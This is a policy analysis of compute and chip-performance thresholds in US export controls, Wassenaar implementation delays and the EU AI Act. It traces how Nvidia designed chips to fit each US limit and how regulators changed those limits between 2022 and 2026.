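The 2022 rule used the same product under the name "bits × TOPS", where TOPS means trillions of operations per second. Commenters complained that neither the rule nor the industry had a settled definition of an "operation". In 2023 the bureau developed a clearer formula, called TPP, with one of its advisory committees. The formula counts each multiply-accumulate step, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, as two operations.

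### The 2022 limit and the chips made to fit it

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. This rate of data exchange, called interconnect bandwidth, matters for training large models because developers use thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly pass results to one another. Officials presumably hoped the bandwidth condition would leave fast chips with slow connections available for smaller jobs.

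Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992. Its connections run at 600 GB/s, so it met both conditions. About a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but needed no licence because its connections ran at only 400 GB/s. In March 2023 the company did the same with its newer chip, the H100. The modified version, the H800, kept the H100's score of 15,824, more than three times that of the restricted A100, and was legal to sell because its connections also ran at 400 GB/s.

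| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | TPP per mm² | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Slower connections between chips were a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software written to make the most of the limited bandwidth. The A800 and H800 complied with the rule. When a commenter suggested that good corporate compliance made further controls unnecessary, the bureau replied that compliance programmes follow the rules as written.

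### October 2023: dropping one test and adding another

In 2023 the bureau wrote that it had learned chips below its limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It removed the interconnect test, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more required a licence, whatever its connection speed. The A800 and H800 both scored above 4,800.

If the bureau had only removed the interconnect test, a company could still have sold many smaller chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, that together did the work of a restricted one. The bureau therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistor designs. The A100 has 826 mm² of silicon, so its density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.04. The new rule restricted data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density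 was 5.92 or more. This threshold is just below the A100's density, so officials probably used the A100 as their benchmark.

If a designer divided an H100 into seven equal chips, each would score about 2,260, below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would remain 19.4. Ten equal chips would score 1,582 each and fall outside the rule, but connecting that many small chips is expensive and reduces efficiency. A designer could instead lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, which would make each chip more expensive.

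The 2023 rule also set lighter controls for somewhat weaker data-centre chips. These applied to chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. To sell one to China, an exporter had to notify the bureau, which had 25 days to review the sale. Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more could use the same notification route, and those below 4,800 were exempt. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285. Within about two months of the rule's release, Nvidia launched a Chinese version with a TPP of roughly 4,700.

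Most of the rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023. On 23 October, the government told Nvidia by letter that the licence requirement for its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately. Nvidia therefore lost almost a month in which the published rule would have let it sell those chips without a licence.

Drafting at this pace produced mistakes. In replying to commenters in the 2023 rule, the bureau said it was keeping the interconnect test, but the new text had dropped the test, as the law firm Baker McKenzie confirmed. In April 2024 the bureau published another rule to fix what Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) lists as "inadvertent errors" and to clarify the two chip-related rules of October 2023.

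### The H20 and the part of a chip that TPP ignores

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was a cut-down H100 with a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. One test for the lighter tier started at a TPP of 2,400, just above the H20's. The other started at 1,600 but required a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's was 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification.

The H20 had about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory was faster, at 4,000 GB/s against 3,350 GB/s. Memory speed matters most during inference, when a trained model is answering questions, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token it produces. The H20 was therefore weak for training but strong for inference. TPP did not reflect that strength because it counts only arithmetic. As developers came to rely more on long computation during inference, the 2023 limits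 covered less and less of what made a chip valuable.

In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. It used a new parameter, memory bandwidth density, and required a licence for any stack that could transfer more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area. Every stack then in production exceeded that. The control targeted Chinese companies buying memory for their own processors. It exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 remained legal.

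### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the bureau issued its most ambitious chip rule, a worldwide licensing system known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier rules had mainly targeted China and countries through which chips might reach it, but this one sorted all countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could import chips almost freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, were to be refused nearly all licences. Each country in between had a general quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each, although approved data-centre companies could import more. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the aim was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

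The rule also contained the first US export control with a compute threshold. Exporting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would have required a licence if the training took 10^26 FLOP or more. The control exempted models whose developers publish the weights, and its threshold could rise as the best of those models improved. Grok-3, the first model known to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training, came out a month later.

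The rule took effect on publication, but companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia campaigned against the rule, arguing that it would manipulate market outcomes and undermine American leadership. The new administration agreed, and days before the deadline the bureau announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. One of the bureau's reasons, according to the risk-intelligence company Kharon, was that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

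The text of the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations because a press release cannot repeal it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing office, for a ruling. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to both houses of Congress before it could take effect. By then the government had not enforced the AI Diffusion Rule for a year.

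The confusion extended to older controls that the rule had restated. On 31 May 2026 the bureau had to issue guidance confirming that a licence requirement from November 2023 still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule was slow to appear. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the department withdrew a draft that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world.

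### From company letters to licence deals

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence for export to China, as would any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or combination of the two. Officials had brought back the kind of measure they dropped in 2023, but without publishing a threshold for other companies to design around. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments.

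In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. In August officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from these sales. The Export Control Reform Act prohibits fees for considering a licence application, so the legal basis of this arrangement was doubtful. Neither the H20 nor any published parameter had changed between April and August. A Chinese buyer or a competing chipmaker could not have predicted any of these decisions from the regulations.

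On 8 December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports. He said AMD could sell its MI325X on the same terms.

### January 2026: a limit above the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into law on 15 January 2026, 38 days later. It was a final rule that took effect on publication, and the bureau did not ask for comments before or after. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, but the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

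The H200 uses the H100's processor, so it has the same TPP of about 15,824, but its memory is faster, with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The bureau evidently chose the products first and set limits just high enough to include both. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, remains under the presumption of denial.

This time the conditions left no reason to design a chip to fit the limit. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, so a new model for China would not. A company's shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50% of what it ships to customers in the United States, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero. Independent American laboratories must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chip's performance. Exporters must certify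 that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and buyers must screen the customers who use the chips remotely.

The easier treatment applies only to chips exported from the United States. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), officials still presume denial if a company ships the same chip to China from anywhere else. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore pass through American customs to qualify. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the government raised tariffs in parallel on chips defined by the same performance thresholds, which looks like its way of collecting the 25%.

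Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a bureau press release. He argued that controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. But the policy depended on China wanting the chips. According to a related headline in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200.

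### The position in December 2026

The latest rule, again an interim final rule, tightens the controls. It took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the bureau released it, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The rule comes amid wide concern about the diversion of advanced chips to China.

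The rule mainly concerns remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import restricted chips can rent them in a data centre in another country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit applies to the chips' combined TPP, so 758 H100s fall just below it. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, those chips would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

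The bureau expected operators to spread customers over several sites, so it counts data centres that share resources as a unified whole as one. It measured density in the 2023 rule for the same reason. A centre that already provides this much computation to Chinese companies has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

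The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States. Chip factories will find it harder to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not restricted. The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the press release. This includes the control on model weights, so no exporter ever had to comply with the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

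### Speed on both sides

The bureau replaced the October 2022 limit in just over a year, which is quick for a regulator, but Nvidia took only about a month to offer a chip that complied with it. Disabling part of an existing chip is much easier than drafting, clearing and publishing a regulation, and designers can work out from the published limit exactly how much to disable. Faster rulemaking would shorten the period in which such chips can be sold legally but cannot eliminate it. The January 2026 conditions seem more promising because they remove the incentive to design chips that just meet the limit. However, they suit a rule that permits specified sales and would be harder to use in one that has to cover every future chip.

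The procedure also does not force officials to decide. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed in October 2023 that this was a concern and asked for suggestions. Three years later, it imposed a control on data centres that serve these companies, using a power it had held throughout.

Supporters of the controls consider speed essential because buyers stockpile whatever they expect to lose access to. One commenter predicted that China would face more pressure to stay at the frontier of AI as chips made elsewhere pulled further ahead, so officials should expect it to try every way around the rules. Some critics in industry wrote that only a small group of specialists could follow the 2022 rule, and that small companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. Others thought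 that foreign manufacturers would replace American parts to avoid US jurisdiction, and that the controls had significantly helped Chinese suppliers. The bureau accepted that its restrictions might create opportunities for Chinese companies and promised to adjust them as necessary.

Allies had little say beforehand. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the 2022 chip control unilateral and promised to replace it if a supplier regime adopted its own. In 2023 it said it would submit the items to Wassenaar, where Russia has a veto. Japan and the Netherlands adopted related controls on chipmaking equipment seven to nine months after the American rule, and the EU added certain advanced chips to its common list in November 2025. During these gaps, the United States relied heavily on its foreign direct product rules, which depend on American technology remaining hard to replace.

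The frequent revisions obscure a disagreement about the limit's purpose. The United States once aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China, which implies a limit that rises as chips improve, as the old limit on exported computers did. In 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected that "sliding scale" and called for as large a lead as possible. The limit therefore stayed at 4,800 while Nvidia's best chips became about seven times as powerful as the A100. The January 2026 rule comes close to restoring the sliding scale, since it lets China apply for chips one generation old. Its ceiling of 21,000 is almost nine times the TPP of the H20, which the government had stopped Nvidia from selling nine months earlier.

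Congress did not vote on either policy, and the 2018 act did not require the government to consult anyone before switching from one to the other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention or at Wassenaar, other governments would have had a chance to object to a proposal to loosen a control so sharply. In the United States, the main check is political pressure after the policy has changed. The November 2026 rule suggests that this pressure can work, though only after a scandal.

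## The delay between an international decision and national law

The US Commerce Department can change its own chip limits in a day, but it took fifteen months to finish enacting what the Wassenaar members agreed in December 2021. Until a government writes an agreed change into its own law, its customs officers cannot enforce it. In the meantime, companies can usually export newly listed items without a licence, but they still have to apply for one to export items that the members agreed to remove.

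### The steps from decision to regulation

Officials first turn the agreed entry into national legal text. They also have to set licensing terms, which each government decides for itself. When the United States enacted the December 2022 changes, it had to decide whether some technology for supersonic engines should stay eligible for a licence exception that covers trusted destinations. It put the changes into effect on 18 October 2023 and took comments on the exception until 4 December, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual-Use Export Controls Updated*.

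Some governments consult before changing their control lists. Japan published a draft list change for comment on 19 October 2026, with replies due by 18 November and no date set for enacting it, according to TIMEWELL (2026). Britain did not consult on its 2023 changes because they were "small in number and technical", according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Military and Dual-Use Lists) (Amendment) Regulations* (2023).

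Legislative scrutiny causes delay only if the change has to wait for it. In the EU, an updated list cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the Council have had two months to object. British ministers use the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House of Parliament votes them down. UK Parliament's *Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2025* (2025) shows that the procedure for these regulations ended on 12 January 2026, almost four weeks after they had taken effect.

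Finally, governments publish the new text and usually give exporters some time to prepare. METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2022), a notice from Japan's trade ministry, allowed two months between publication and entry into force. The ministry allowed three months for the changes it published in November 2025. Britain's spring 2025 regulations took effect three weeks after ministers laid them before Parliament.

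### How long four governments took

The table gives the dates on which changes to the dual-use list took effect. The British dates are for Great Britain only.

| Wassenaar decision | Government | In force | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | United States | 15 August 2022 (part); 24 February and 14 March 2023 (rest) | 8 to 15 |
| December 2021 | Japan | 6 December 2022 | 12 |
| December 2021 | EU | 12 January 2023 | 13 |
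| December 2021 | UK | 31 March 2023 | 15 |
| December 2022 | UK | 13 July 2023 | 7 |
| December 2022 | United States | 18 October 2023 | 10 |
| December 2022 | EU | 16 December 2023 | 12 |
| December 2023 | UK | 1 April 2024 | 4 |
| December 2023 | EU | 8 November 2024 | 11 |
| December 2023 | United States | Still pending in September 2025 | Over 20 |

Britain's delay fell from fifteen months to four under the same parliamentary procedure, so most of the earlier delay must have come before the regulations reached Parliament. The dates come from notices by the Export Control Joint Unit, the British licensing office. *NTE 2023/12* (2023) does not name the Wassenaar meeting behind the July 2023 changes, but the entries match those in the American rule for December 2022. By *NTE 2024/04* (2024), the office was enacting the previous December's decisions within four months.

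The United States can move quickly on items it considers urgent. In August 2022, it controlled four technologies from the December 2021 decisions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes*. Two were gallium oxide and diamond substrates, the base layers for a new type of semiconductor. Japan controlled the same substrates almost four months later.

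Less urgent changes can wait for years. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reported that the US rule for the December 2023 decisions was on the government's agenda. The rule was still on it nine months later, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The later agenda also set a July 2025 target for controlling certain metal powders for 3D printing and modules with programmable chips. By 2026 officials no longer expected to act on these controls within a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. Japan has controlled both items since 14 February 2026, according to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2025).

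A one-year delay may be tolerable for lasers or engine parts, but frontier training compute grows about fivefold in that time. A compute threshold meant to follow the largest training runs would therefore be about five times too low when it took effect.

### The EU's yearly update

The European Commission collects the decisions of all four supplier regimes and enacts them together once a year. Its 2025 update incorporated the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list of July 2024 and the missile regime's annex of 14 March 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. The update took effect on 15 November 2025, 20 months after the date of the missile annex. The *Summary of amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2023* (2023) covers decisions going back to February 2022, the earliest of which took effect 22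 months later.

When the 2025 update came into force, the EU's control list included every change that Wassenaar had adopted. Twenty days later Wassenaar published its next list, and the EU's was out of date again. The 2026 update also took effect just before the December plenary, on 20 November.

Parliament's right to object accounts for little of this delay. The Commission adopted the 2025 update nine months after the Wassenaar decision, and the objection period and publication added just over two months. A second update each year would shorten the wait, but companies would have to recheck their products twice a year.

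The EU list also applies in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit arrangements, while Great Britain has its own dual-use list. As a result, the changes Wassenaar members agreed in December 2023 took effect in Great Britain in April 2024 and in Northern Ireland in November. For seven months, a company with factories in Belfast and Glasgow had to check the same product against two versions of the list.

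### Eight years for intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control tools for breaking into computers and phones, after researchers had found European spyware on dissidents' devices. They defined "intrusion software" as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's defences, and then either takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The new entries covered the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the intrusion software itself, so carrying an infected phone abroad did not count as a controlled export.

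Most of the trouble came from the word "technology". A researcher who finds a security flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, and such a program can easily meet the definition of intrusion software. Explaining it to a foreign manufacturer could then count as exporting technology for developing such software. Export controls generally exempt published information, so the researcher could have published the flaw without a licence but might have needed one to warn the manufacturer privately.

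The EU put the entries into force at the end of 2014. The US Bureau of Industry and Security often starts with a binding rule, but in May 2015 it published a draft and invited comments. The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada, allowed few exceptions, and set a presumption of denial for products that exploit flaws unknown to the manufacturer.

The bureau received almost 300 comments. Critics objected to the draft's scope and licensing burdens, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Commerce Dept.'s security bureau finalizes rule covering export controls related to cyber*. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so members of a multinational security team could have needed licences to talk to one another in the same office. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from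 a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with.

In 2016 the United States asked the other members to reopen the text. They agreed on the main changes in December 2017. These exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and replaced the control on software that communicates with intrusion software with a narrower one on software for commanding and controlling it. The bureau took almost four more years to issue its interim final rule, in October 2021. After a postponement, the rule took effect on 7 March 2022, with a new licence exception for most legitimate security work.

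The United States took 99 months to put the agreement into law. The bureau published its draft after 17 months, and the members corrected the text 31 months later. The remaining 51 months came after the correction, so faulty drafting cannot explain the longest part of the delay.

But the delay did expose faults in the 2013 Wassenaar entries on computer security. Export-control specialists had written them much as they would for hardware, where making a weapon and defending against it are usually different jobs. In computer security, attackers and defenders write much of the same code. The people who could have pointed this out noticed the problem when a US agency asked them to comment on draft licensing rules, seventeen months after governments had agreed on the wording. Some of their alarm was about the American draft, which was stricter than Wassenaar required, and security research in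 Europe continued under the 2013 text. Still, Wassenaar's members accepted that the text itself needed to be corrected.

### When a change binds at home

No court would treat a change to the Wassenaar list as law by itself, but changes to a treaty annex are less straightforward. The additions to the chemical weapons schedules, for example, entered into force for all parties on 7 June 2020, but the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) told governments to work out how to implement them under their own constitutional processes.

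Canada gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes entered into force for it, 243 days after 7 June 2020. The convention has no opt-out from such changes, so Canada was presumably bound internationally from the June date, and the later date probably reflects a domestic step. The delay is very unlikely to have been a sign of opposition, because Canada was one of the three sponsors of the original proposal.

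The convention also did not specify what a government must declare, or when, after a schedule changes, so the OPCW's staff had to derive deadlines from the existing rules. They gave governments until 2 October 2020 to declare any facility that was already working with the newly listed chemicals but had not previously needed to be declared.

Constitutions differ on whether a change to a threshold or list needs a further domestic act. Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions and decisions of international institutions that can bind everyone become binding once the government publishes them. In Britain and Canada, a treaty generally changes people's rights and duties only through domestic legislation. Even in the Netherlands, a new list entry may need a national law to establish the licensing office and set the penalties.

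A federal appeals court in Washington confronted the question in *NRDC v. EPA* in 2006. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005, except for critical uses the parties agreed to allow. In 2004 the parties approved about 8,900 tonnes for American critical uses the following year, and called for existing stocks to be taken into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then wrote a rule permitting those uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group, sued, arguing that the rule allowed more new production than the parties' decisions permitted, given the stocks companies already held.

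The court rejected the challenge. It held that the parties' decisions were political commitments, enforceable through diplomacy but not in American courts. If the decisions were law, Congress would have let an international body write binding American rules after the Senate had approved the treaty. The court thought this would raise serious constitutional problems, so it read the treaty and the Clean Air Act, which implements it, to avoid them.

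It therefore did not decide whether Congress could explicitly grant such a power. The Clean Air Act comes close in one respect, because its definition of the Montreal Protocol includes "adjustments" adopted by the parties, which are changes to the limits on already covered substances made through a formal procedure. The decisions on methyl bromide were not adjustments. After this case, a treaty body cannot safely rely on general statutory wording to make its revised thresholds bind American companies.

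### Referring to the current list

A national law can avoid most of the delay by referring to the current version of an international list, whatever that is at the time. British lawyers call this an ambulatory reference. Since 2015, the Merchant Shipping Act has let ministers use these references in regulations, so an amendment to SOLAS, the ship safety convention, can take effect in Britain on the same day as it does internationally. An ordinary reference covers only one version of a list and has to be updated when the list changes. For example, the Isle of Man applies British export controls, but it needed its own order to adopt the March 2023 changes, according to the Isle of Man Government's *Export Notice Export Control (Military and Dual-Use Lists)* (2023).

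American drug law shortens the process, but an official still has to act. When the 1961 narcotics treaty requires control of a substance, the Attorney General must place it on a national schedule and may skip the usual findings and procedures.

The objection to automatic reference is that a parliament gives up control over a law that voters will still hold it responsible for. Wassenaar's members negotiate in private, and an exporter who breaks the resulting rules can face criminal penalties. The British regulations of May 2025 updated the lists and also raised the maximum fine for some export offences from £1,000 to £2,500, as the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/13* (2025) explains.

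Adopting routine changes automatically takes little control away from a legislature. British members of parliament can only accept or reject regulations like those of 2023 as a whole, and for those regulations ministers gave them a short memorandum and no full impact assessment. The objection to automatic adoption is much stronger when a change introduces a new kind of restriction. If American law had referred automatically to the Wassenaar list, the 2013 entries on intrusion software would have applied to American researchers during the four years governments spent correcting them. A legislature could reasonably let deletions and small changes to existing numbers take effect automatically, but require a domestic decision before a new entry does.

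## Compute thresholds in EU and US AI law: who may change them

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission adjust the 10^25 FLOP threshold that decides which AI developers have the heaviest duties, but not the duties themselves, which Parliament and the Council wrote into the law. The Commission has held this power since 1 August 2024 and has not used it. American laws set the threshold at 10^26, and changing it has required anything from a decision by one government department to a new act of a state legislature.

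### What crossing 10^25 FLOP does

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform many different tasks, such as a large language model. It carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high impact capabilities under *Article 51* unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based.

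Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model carries systemic risk must also test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce risks at EU level. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model carries systemic risk.

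These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They became enforceable a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

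Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers book their chips in advance, so they usually know that they will cross the threshold before they do. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. A company that plans a run above the threshold, such as one of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, therefore has to notify the Commission before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company has to keep counting, because later fine-tuning adds to the total.

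### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that the model does not present systemic risk, but it has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than one at 9 × 10^25. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because in its view the provider still has to manage the underlying risk.

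The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The European Commission also says in the guidelines that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. As the frontier advances, a model just above 10^25 FLOP becomes less likely to be among the most advanced, so its provider should find the presumption easier to rebut. Grok-3 had already used 46 times the threshold by early 2025. Rebuttals can therefore partly substitute for a higher threshold. But each company has to make its own case and comply in the meantime. The Commission has to hear the company before rejecting its arguments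 and give reasons for each decision. Raising the threshold would release all of these companies from the presumption at once, and everyone could see the new threshold.

### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act. *Article 97* (European Commission) sets out the procedure. The Commission must first consult experts chosen by each member state, but it does not need their approval. It notifies Parliament and the Council when it adopts the act. Either can object within three months or extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the new number takes effect throughout the EU, and no member state or company can opt out. It can take effect sooner if both say early that they will not object.

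Parliament can block a change by a majority of all its members, and the Council can do so by a qualified majority of governments, but neither can substitute its own number. A few governments therefore cannot stop a change, whereas a single government can at Wassenaar.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force would remain valid. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless either opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends. The Commission must report on its use of the power by about November 2028.

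In an online Q&A about the Act, the European Commission lists the threshold among the parts it can change without the full legislative procedure. It would do so by delegated act, which can change only non-essential parts of a law, so it could not abolish the duties that come with systemic risk this way. It is less clear whether the Commission could raise the threshold so far that no model reached it. That would change only a number, but it would come close to repealing the presumption, and Article 51(3) allows changes only so that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". A court would probably treat that phrase as a limit.

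### What "shall adopt ... when necessary" requires

Article 51(3) provides that the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts "when necessary", which obliges the Commission to act but lets it judge when action is needed. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that it "may update" the threshold, while the later European Commission FAQ says that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes 10^25 as an initial threshold that "should be adjusted over time".

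EU courts can rule that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act, and they have done so over delegated acts. A 2012 law on biocides (products such as disinfectants and insecticides) required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late.

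Article 51(3) contains no date like the one Sweden could point to in the biocides law, so anyone suing over the compute threshold would have to prove that a change had become necessary. Judges usually leave such technical assessments to the Commission. The Act requires a yearly review of its list of high-risk AI uses, which includes certain uses in hiring and policing. Parliament and the Council could have required a yearly review of the threshold too.

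The wording of Article 51(3) also allows the threshold to be either raised or lowered. It gives two examples of developments that might justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes large training runs more common.

On balance the Act favours raising the threshold, because it defines high impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. In its 2024 answers, the Commission justified this approach by noting that the set of models with systemic risk may change as society adapts to more advanced ones. That is plausible for risks such as convincing fake text, which people can learn to distrust, but much less so for help with making a biological weapon.

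### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a single model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute. It may do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. It has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*:

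- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- capabilities, including test results, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

Only the criterion on reach includes a number. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must still weigh the other criteria before deciding how to classify the model. It can amend the list of criteria by delegated act, under the same procedure as for the compute threshold.

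The Act lets the Commission designate small models with dangerous abilities, including those trained on a larger model's outputs. Designation protects people more slowly than the threshold does, because a company that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission before training, whereas the Commission can designate a model only after somebody has noticed what it can do. The extra duties then begin only when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

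The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025 and must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. Its pages on Article 51 and Article 52 link to the guidelines but not to the list, and neither those pages nor its FAQ mentions any model designated under Annex XIII. The Commission therefore seems not to have used this power either, although it is harder to be sure because companies have a right to keep trade secrets out of the list.

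### Moving the line by counting differently

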